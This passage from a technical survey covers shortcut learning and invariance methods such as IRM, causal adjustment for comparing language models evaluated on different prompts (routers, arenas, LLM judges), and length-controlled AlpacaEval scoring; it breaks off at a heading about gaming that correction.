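| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

With training environments of equal size, a model that used only colour would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. A model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in both. Using both would be no more accurate in training than using colour alone, because when the two conflict, the odds favouring colour are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, against 3 to 1 for shape, so the best guess is always the label that colour indicates.

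The penalty works because colour predicts the label more strongly in one training environment than in the other. The best output for a colour, in log-odds, is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single output is best in both. For shape, the best output is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
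| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

Standard training here means minimizing the average error over all the training data. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy without being told that colour was the problem. Its advantage was much smaller in another version of the task, from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). With 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% in the new environment and standard training reached 69.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%.

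### Why invariance methods fail

Two training environments were enough for the coloured digits, but IRM's mathematical guarantee for the linear case requires about d − r + d/r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 50, that is 52 environments. They must also differ in ways that matter, so randomly splitting one dataset into 52 parts would not help.

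*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the choice of environments matters. In its hardest version of the coloured digits, colour pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time. The methods' worst results were far below their typical ones when the paper added an environment in which colour pointed to the right label 70% of the time, but much closer when it added one in which colour pointed to the wrong label 80% of the time.

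Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear models such as neural networks. The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help, a weaker condition than having the same relation to the label everywhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that it failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour rather than shape was the stable clue.

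In anticausal prediction, where the label produces the input, even the right feature may have an unstable relation to the label. Suppose a shadow on a chest X-ray is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A shadow would then raise the probability of pneumonia to about 84% at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, but to only about 11% at the NIH, where 1.2% did. A method that requires the same probability everywhere would have to discard the shadow, although it is a genuine sign of the disease. Comparing patients with the same label avoids this problem, because the shadow is equally common among pneumonia patients at both hospitals.

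IRM can also fail on anticausal data even when its assumptions seem to hold. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied it to coloured digits whose labels had no cause in the causal graph, and tried two ways of dividing the images into environments. IRM never did better than standard training, though a model given grey images worked perfectly.

Careful comparisons have given discouraging results for the whole family of methods. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper, published DomainBed, which compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets. According to *Spawrious* (2023), standard training did about as well on average as the specialized methods when all were carefully tuned. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

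*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that domain generalization methods significantly outperformed standard training only when the spurious correlation was so strong that the standard model did worse than chance after the correlation reversed. Even then, they were far less accurate than a model that ignored the spurious feature.

### Do causal features predict better in new environments?

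These comparisons don't show whether the algorithms failed to find the causal features or the causal features were no better to begin with. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the second possibility by choosing the features themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects including health, income, education and voting. Each dataset had natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

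They classified the features by consulting research, government sources and a medical practitioner. Some of their classifications of the 25 diabetes features are listed below.

| Class | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | Meets the causal criterion, or plausibly affects the label, even if the label may also affect it | The features above, plus obesity, diet and exercise |
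| Anticausal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, tuned them using only data from the training environments, and measured accuracy in both the training environments and a new one. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strictly causal one in every task.

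Besides being less accurate overall, the causal features generally did not lose less accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with the causal features than with all the features. The causal features had a clear advantage only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. This makes sense for diabetes. Nastl and Hardt don't classify high blood pressure as a cause of the disease, but it is a common consequence and will likely remain one in the next group of patients.

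The algorithms designed to find causes did no better. In the eight tasks with enough environments to run them, IRM and four related methods never improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

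Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features. They checked for this by removing causal features one at a time, adding other features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random feature sets for each task. Across these checks, smaller sets clearly outperformed the full feature set in only one task, which was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. All of those smaller sets left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

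A more serious objection is that the causal sets contained too little information. The two tasks about intensive care had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The theoretical guarantee of stability applies to the complete set of direct causes, which a dataset rarely includes. The results for the arguably causal sets weaken this objection, since those sets were much larger and still did not beat the full set of features.

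The theory also guarantees only that a model based on the causes will have the smallest worst-case error if the other features can change by any amount. That model may not be the best after the moderate changes that usually separate two states or two groups of patients. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong. They also offer a simple explanation for their results. If environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind is the same everywhere, and a model with all the features can come closest to it.

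Their study is therefore good evidence against discarding non-causal features from ordinary tabular data in the hope of better predictions. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks such as SNLI, which are meant to measure an ability, because a model that uses "not" as a shortcut could be accurate on every crowdsourced dataset and still lack that ability.

### Whether the test contains a harmful shift

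Standard training may also do well because shortcuts don't lower accuracy in the test environments. Across many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in familiar environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The coloured digits show the opposite pattern, as standard training beat IRM by about 17 points in the training environments but lost to it by about 50 in the test environment.

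In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the upward pattern is a sign of a badly chosen test. They derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed the pattern. For a related test of causal representations, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* requires the non-causal correlation to reverse or become weak enough in the new environment.

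A dataset can also contain a harmful shift that doesn't show up in the average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern did not hold. They found subsets, some of them more than half of the test set, in which models that did better in the familiar environment did worse in the new one. A search for failures will tend to find some by chance, so it matters that the examples in these subsets were also similar in meaning.

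Large pretrained models complicate such tests because they may already have seen data like the "new" environment. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not well separated and suggests that these benchmarks are too easy for large models. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the concern that rising scores may reflect stronger pretraining rather than better methods for handling new environments.

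### When benchmarks for spurious correlations disagree

Some benchmarks build in the spurious correlation, which avoids the problem of a missing shift. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Researchers score models by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. If 95% of the test pictures had the expected background, a model that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

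Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods and found that the benchmarks often disagreed about which was best. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of objects photographed in different contexts. Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

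- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty than with those that don't.

The third criterion requires a measure of difficulty. They train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, then calculate

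K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | standard model) ].

A high K means that discouraging use of the spurious correlation makes the worst group's labels much easier to predict. A K near or below zero suggests that something else makes the task hard. The table gives spread as a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column is higher when agreement between benchmarks drops more steeply as the difference between their K values grows.

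| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on image backgrounds, failed all three criteria, and MultiNLI failed the third. A method's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is therefore a poor guide to how well it removes spurious correlations elsewhere, though models may still rely on negation words. Bell and colleagues do not fault MultiNLI, since its makers had not designed it for this purpose.

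Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method that had the highest average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Matching on K gave the best or joint-best worst-group accuracy on five of the eight datasets.

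By Bell and colleagues' figures, the closest-benchmark rule improved worst-group accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 points over the usual practice of averaging all benchmarks, while averaging only the valid benchmarks improved it by about 0.8. The choice of datasets also somewhat favored the closest-benchmark rule, because they had made one of the datasets, Citybirds, as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Their evidence for leaving out invalid benchmarks is therefore at least as good as their evidence for relying on the most similar one.

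Computing K also requires knowing which group each example belongs to. K depends on the model, so its values for image and text benchmarks are not comparable. Researchers still use Waterbirds and NICO++ together. For example, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) evaluates a new method on both. Such benchmarks still cover few kinds of shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected a wider range of spurious correlations for models that process both images and text, and the best model it tested in mid-2025 scored only 37.9%.

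### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

Benchmarks often provide hundreds of examples that contradict the spurious correlation, which a hospital with a small dataset may not have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harsher conditions. They used five image datasets. For four of them, they made two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In at least one class of each version, 98% of the images had the same value of the spurious feature, which left eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance.

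Each method was applied to the same biased models. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest error. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers from every group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model's prediction changes. A teacher then identifies the edits that did not change the true class, and the model trains on those edited images with their original labels. The results below are some of the worst-group accuracies, in percent, and "balanced" means that the spurious correlation affected both classes equally.

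| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, balanced | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces with a watermark, unbalanced | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Tissue from two hospitals, balanced | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Tissue from two hospitals, unbalanced | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine dataset versions, but it lowered accuracy for the worst group on one version of the tissue images. Its overall lead deserves some caution because Bender had helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, used in place of a human expert. DFR also had to reuse the original training images, and in most cases it had only 32 of them. Delzer and Bender did not test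 IRM.

All the methods except CFKD also needed labels showing which images contained the spurious feature. When Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels automatically, by grouping images according to which parts the model had relied on, they could not get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. For some of the others, inaccurate labels gave better results than correct ones. On the balanced squares, Group DRO's average accuracy across groups was 61.3% with correct labels and 64.2% with inaccurate ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the tiny validation sets. When a rare group has two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can determine which version of a model looks best.

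## Comparing models that were tested on different prompts

In usage logs, routers and public arenas, each prompt usually goes to only one or two models, so a model's average score depends partly on which prompts it received. Analysts can adjust for this if they have measured enough about the prompts.

### What to adjust for

The backdoor criterion defines "enough". It is the earlier rule about what to hold fixed: A, the model that answers, must not affect any variable in L, the set to adjust for, and L must block every backdoor path between A and the outcome Y. If L meets the criterion and positivity holds, the score that model a would get if it answered all the prompts is

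E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ P(L = l) · E[Y | A = a, L = l].

The formula weights the success rates by P(L = l), the mix of prompts across the whole log, while a raw average weights the same rates by P(L = l | A = a), the mix of prompts that model a received.

Suppose a log holds 2,000 queries, and the router sent most of the hard ones to the larger of two models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
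| Easy queries solved | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard queries solved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Raw score | 85% | 63.5% |
| Adjusted score (half easy, half hard) | 65% | 77.5% |

The small model's raw score is 21.5 points higher, although the large model does better on both easy and hard queries. When the scores are adjusted to an even mix of the two, the large model leads by 12.5 points. The size of its lead depends on the mix, because it leads by 5 points on easy queries and by 20 on hard ones. In an application where 90% of queries are easy, it would lead by 6.5 points.

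### Three ways to estimate the adjusted score

The last row of the table comes from stratifying, which applies the formula directly. When there are too many variables for a table, the analyst can use regression instead. The analyst trains a predictor of success for each model, applies each predictor to all 2,000 queries, including those that went to the other model, and averages its predictions. The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate the predictions are for queries that the model rarely received.

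Weighting requires the propensity, which is the probability that a given kind of query goes to a given model, rather than a prediction of success. It counts each outcome 1/propensity times. Easy queries had a 90% chance of going to the small model and hard queries had a 10% chance, so each success on an easy query counts 1.11 times and each success on a hard query counts ten times. The small model's 810 successes on easy queries become 900 and its 40 on hard queries become 400. The total is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%, as before.

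Either way, the small model's score becomes less precise. Its standard error rises from 1.1 to 2.5 points, because half of the adjusted score depends on just 100 queries.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

(1/n) Σ { m(Lᵢ) + [1(Aᵢ = a) / e(Lᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − m(Lᵢ)) }.

Here m is the predicted success of model a, e is its propensity, and 1(Aᵢ = a) equals 1 if model a answered query i and 0 otherwise. The first term is the regression estimate. The second term weights the prediction errors on the queries that model a answered.

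Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that the small model solves 60% of hard queries, as the large one does. Regression alone would then estimate the small model's overall accuracy at 75%. But the small model solved only 40 of its 100 hard queries, 20 fewer than predicted. Each hard query has a weight of ten, so the weighted shortfall is 200. Dividing this by 2,000 gives a correction of 10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 65%.

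If the predictions are right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 50%, weighting alone gives the raw 85%. The doubly robust estimate is still 65%, because the prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weights have no effect. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 73%. The doubly robust estimate is therefore correct if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

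Double machine learning uses flexible machine-learning models for both parts. It adds cross-fitting, which splits the data into several portions and makes predictions for each portion using models trained on the others, so no query's outcome influences its own prediction. The remaining bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so two models that are each off by 5% might leave a bias of about 0.25%. If L leaves a backdoor path open, no estimator can remove the resulting bias.

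### When a model never saw some kinds of prompt

If the router had sent no hard queries to the small model, that model's score on an even mix could be anywhere from 45% (if it failed every hard query) to 95% (if it solved them all).

Stratifying leaves an empty cell and weighting divides by zero, so both make this failure of positivity obvious. Regression is more dangerous because it still returns a number, extrapolated from the easy queries. The doubly robust estimator then returns much the same number, because it has no answers to hard queries that it could use to correct the regression's prediction.

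A score is also unreliable when the model received very few prompts of one kind. If the small model had answered 10 hard queries instead of 100, the standard error of its score on an even mix would be 7.8 points. Analysts often cap large weights to reduce this noise, but capping introduces bias. In the original example, capping the weights at 5 and dividing by their total would raise the small model's score from 65% to 73%. A safer option is to compare the models only on the kinds of prompt that both received, though the result then applies only to those kinds.

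### Coding agents and routers

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, measured how often maintainers accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) from five coding agents. They stratified the 7,156 pull requests by type of work. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. The mix of work also differed between agents, with new features making up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 29.2% of GitHub Copilot's.

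OpenAI Codex had an overall acceptance rate of 77.9%, compared with 61.6% for Devin. The mix of tasks can't explain all of this gap, because Codex also led on bug fixes alone, by 83.0% to 45.6%. Devin did better on tests (64.7% against 59.6%), but only six of the 64 comparisons within task types were statistically significant, and this was not one of them. The date was another possible confounder, since the data on Devin began almost five months before the data on Codex. In the 11 weeks with data on all five agents, the gap between Codex and Devin narrowed from 16 percentage points to 12.

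Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews and Codex's 1.39, but adjusting for the number of reviews could break the first condition of the backdoor criterion. A flawed pull request may attract more reviews, which would make the number of reviews partly an effect of the agent. Pinna and colleagues also kept only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which could introduce selection bias. They don't claim that the differences are causal, and they note that they could not control for the users' expertise or the repositories.

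Researchers can also use logs to train a router. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) did this with SPROUT, a benchmark that records how 13 models answered each of 44,241 prompts. They simulated a log by keeping one model's result per prompt, trained routers on that log, and measured the quality of the answers from the models the routers chose. The scores below ignore cost.

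| What the router learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Predictions with no correction for how the log arose | 66.9 |
| A separate regression for each model | 83.3 |
| A regression on doubly robust estimates | 83.5 |
| Doubly robust estimates, training the router to choose well | 85.0 |
| The results of all 13 models on every prompt | 86.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the simple regressions. Using doubly robust estimates in a regression added only 0.2 points, and training the router directly on the choice of model added another 1.5.

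The simulated log was easier to learn from than many real logs would be, because a real router may never send some prompts to some models. In the simulation, a model that would answer a prompt correctly was about 2.7 times as likely to receive it as one that would fail, so every model had at least a 3% chance of receiving every prompt.

The simulation was also harder than the theory allows because the choice of model depended on whether each model would succeed, which the prompt's measured features can only partly predict. Adjusting for those features therefore did not fully block the backdoor path. This probably had little effect on the results here, since the best router still came within about a point of the one trained on complete results.

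### Rankings from public arenas

On Chatbot Arena and similar platforms, a user submits a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Some pairs of models may be compared more often than others, or on different kinds of prompt. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the doubly robust approach to this setting with a method called DMLRank.

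For each prompt and pair of models, DMLRank first estimates the probability of each verdict and the probability that the arena would collect a verdict on that pair. It then defines a ranking score as a function of the verdict probabilities, such as a model's average probability of beating the others. The simple "plug-in" estimate averages this score over all prompts. DMLRank adds a correction based on the real verdicts, giving more weight to pairs that the arena rarely compared and to verdicts that strongly affect the score.

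On synthetic data with known true scores, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 5 to 20% of the time for the plug-in estimate, compared with 85 to 97% for DMLRank. With 1,000 prompts, DMLRank also reduced the error in the average-win-rate score from 0.38 to 0.15.

The method also produced plausible rankings of 20 models from 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, broadly in line with an earlier ranking. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this result can't show that the adjustment was correct. The data were also sparse, with an average of about 174 prompts for each of the 190 pairs of models. The paper describes this lack of overlap as a practical limitation.

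An arena that chooses its own pairs can avoid part of the problem by giving each pair a minimum probability of appearing. DMLRank has a rule that does this while favouring comparisons on which raters tend to disagree. In a simulation, the rule gave a slightly smaller error than random selection (0.130 against 0.141 for the average-win-rate score), but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in these figures.

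### Missing ratings as selection bias

Raters sometimes skip a reply or abandon the task, and they may do so more often for some kinds of content. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are about sensitive topics, and 30% of those are unsafe, compared with 10% of the rest, so 20% are unsafe overall. If raters complete 50% of the sensitive cases and 90% of the others, 17% of the rated replies will be unsafe. Weighting each sensitive rating by 1/0.5 and each of the others by 1/0.9 restores the 20%. This correction fails if raters are also more likely to skip a sensitive reply when it is unsafe, because the chance of a missing rating then depends on the rating itself.

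Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for missing ratings and for differences between the raters and the eventual users at the same time. They ask an LLM judge to rate each reply as a person of a given age, sex or background might. A second model learns to predict the human ratings from these "persona" ratings and from features of the rater and the text. The estimate is

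average prediction in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) among completed ratings.

The weights are larger for cases that are common in the target population but that raters seldom completed. Poor persona ratings make the predictions less accurate, but the second term can correct for that if the weights are good.

They tested the method on PRISM and DICES, two sets of real conversations with chatbots, and removed ratings at rates like those in the original studies. In DICES, for example, the researchers had excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

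| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the completed human ratings | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which assumes that ratings are missing purely by chance | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, with each part of the weight estimated separately | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with the whole weight estimated at once | 93% | 86% |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they estimate the weights, so knowing that a method is doubly robust is little help in predicting how well it will work on text. The separate approach divides one uncertain estimate by another, which can make the weights very noisy.

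GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings in PRISM, so that result is weaker evidence about people than it looks. For the main tests, Guerdan and colleagues also created the persona ratings by adding errors to the ratings they were trying to predict. They did try real LLM personas on DICES, and several gave similar coverage even though their correlation with the human ratings was 0.43 or less. The method still requires similar raters in both populations to give similar content the same ratings.

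### Correcting a judge with a small trusted sample

When researchers can run every model on the same prompts, the prompts no longer confound the comparison, but trustworthy scores are still scarce. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had five configurations of Llama models answer the same 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. One was an exact copy of the base configuration, and another had instructions to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, scored every reply. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted scores.

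The method has three steps:

1. Obtain trusted scores for a small sample of replies from the base configuration, and fit a rising curve that converts the cheap scores into trusted ones.
2. Apply the curve to every configuration's replies and average the results, adding the average error that the curve makes on the trusted sample.
3. Obtain a few trusted scores for each other configuration and test whether the curve's average error there is zero.

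With trusted scores for 5% of replies, the method put 99% of pairs of configurations in the right order. Across all sample sizes and shares of trusted scores, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the uncorrected judge. These figures are slightly inflated for every method, because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration. A method that recognised only that configuration and guessed the order of the other six pairs would still average 70%.

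The correction mattered more for the scores themselves. Confidence intervals based on the raw judge never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The third step also revealed that the curve overestimated the unhelpful configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Landesberg and Narayan would not report a score for it. Since the trusted scores came from GPT-5, the experiment shows that corrected scores from a cheap judge can approximate those from an expensive one, but not that they would match human opinion.

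They also tried to score the other configurations using only the base configuration's replies, which they reweighted. Each reply's weight is the probability that the configuration being scored would have written it, divided by the probability that the base would. This method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

The rankings were wrong because positivity failed, which a common check did not detect. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, and it was below 1% of the real sample for the configurations that differed from the base. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80% but did not fix the rankings. Only 19 to 49% of the base's replies were typical of what those configurations would write, and reweighting cannot supply replies missing from the log. The doubly robust estimator also used new replies, but it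 ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, no better than the 94.4% from the new replies alone.

Long replies make the problem worse because the ratios for each word are multiplied together. If another model gave each of 500 words a probability just 2% lower, the weight of the whole reply would be about 1/24,000. *OTROPE* (2026) also describes these ratios as highly unstable and proposes an estimator that avoids them. According to *The Replay Gap* (2026), switching an agent to another model midway through a task also changes the situations that follow, and a log of the first model's run does not contain these new situations.

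### Does the prompt text capture difficulty?

Most of these methods adjust for difficulty using the prompt's text or a list of numbers that summarises it. Whether that is enough depends more on how the model was chosen than on how well the text predicts success.

If a program (a router) chose the model by reading only the prompt, controlling for the full text blocks the backdoor path, even if the text predicts success poorly, because nothing else could have influenced both the choice and the outcome. A summary of the text may omit something the router used. For instance, DMLRank reduced each Chatbot Arena prompt to an estimate of its toxicity and 100 numbers based on its words, which might not distinguish an easy algebra problem from a hard one. A router's operator can avoid this problem by randomizing some of the choices and recording the probability of each, so that weighting requires no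 measure of difficulty.

Results from RouterArena, a benchmark for routers, suggest that such summaries miss a lot. *OrcaRouter* (2026) reports that the best single model scored 70.3 on the benchmark's 8,400 prompts and that choosing the best of ten models for each prompt would score 80.7. A router fitted with the results of all ten reached 74.1, just over a third of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gap may be due to luck in individual replies, which no description of the prompt could predict.

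The prompt text is much less likely to be enough for backdoor adjustment when users choose the model themselves. A programmer might save a stronger model for a messy repository without mentioning the mess in the prompt. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough.

Like the difficulty of prompts, users' tastes can affect the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon and like such replies more than other users do. Their expertise can make jargon look more popular than it would be with the general public, even in an arena with anonymous models, where expertise can't affect which model a user chooses to ask.

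A small randomized experiment can help when the logs are not enough to compare models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers readers who like concise writing, and who therefore choose a model for its concise style and rate it highly. No adjustment for the prompt would remove that bias. The paper proposes assigning models at random to a small group of users and using their ratings to learn r(x, m), the expected rating of reply m to prompt x. The analyst then runs each model on stored prompts and averages r over that model's replies.

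Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the new replies together identify each model's average rating. The large log can make the estimate more precise but is not needed to remove the bias. They compared six estimators, from one that ignores the log to one that relies on it entirely, and none was best in every setting. The proof requires that the experiment include the kinds of reply that each model produces and that the stored prompt contain everything about the user that affects the reply. It covers only single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's reactions influence what the model writes next.

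## Removing the effect of length and style from judged scores

Even when every model answers the same prompts, their scores can differ because their replies differ in length. The AlpacaEval judge tended to pick longer replies, and voters in public arenas do too. Several leaderboards now use regression to estimate how a model would score if its replies matched its opponent's in length or style.

### What it means to hold length fixed

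Difficulty was a confounder in the router's logs, but reply length in AlpacaEval is a mediator, because the model determines how long its replies are. The raw win rate is therefore already a fair measure of how often this judge prefers one model's replies to another's. Adjusting for length doesn't correct an error in that figure. It answers a different question, about the part of the model's effect that does not pass through length. This is a controlled direct effect, with length held at a fixed value. If M is the model, D is how much longer its reply is than the baseline's, and Y = 1 is a win, the length-controlled win rate is

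P(Y = 1 | do(M = m, D = 0)).

The controlled direct effect is the difference between this figure and 50%, the baseline's score against itself.

Existing verdicts can be used to estimate a model's effect on the verdict at a fixed reply length only if two conditions hold. First, nothing unmeasured can affect both the choice of model and the verdict. This is true because every model gets the same instructions. Second, nothing unmeasured can affect both the length of a reply and the verdict. The benchmark's design does nothing to ensure the second condition, and most objections to length control concern it.

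### The AlpacaEval regression

Dubois and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum s into a probability, logistic(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x,

P(m wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(D/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ].

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term divides D by σ, the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The coefficient φ is the strength of the effect for this model.
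- The instruction term uses γₓ, the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and lets models differ in how much difficulty affects them.

After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and φ is 0.8. If the model's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the regression predicts that the model would lose most comparisons if the replies were equally long.

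Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 40% against another model, that model scores 60% against it.

They include the instruction term to make the estimates more precise, but it may also reduce bias. A request for code, for example, could affect both how much longer one model's reply is and which reply wins. This would open a backdoor path between length and verdict. Controlling for the instruction would block some of it, but one number per instruction is unlikely to block all of it.

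### How well it worked in 2024

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for four of the six models.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
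| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction reduced the gap between the two prompts from 41 to 10 points for the baseline and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1 the gap shrank only from 15 to 12 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. The correction looks more successful on Dubois and colleagues' measure, which divides the variation in a model's scores by their average, because the correction raised the weaker models' scores. The remaining gaps may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

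The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. An older version of GPT-4, whose replies were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Snorkel-Mistral, an open model whose replies were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

After the length correction, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard because its voters favour long replies too. If the improvement is real, it may mean only that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did, and the corrected score could still favour length.

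### Gaming the correction by cutting replies short

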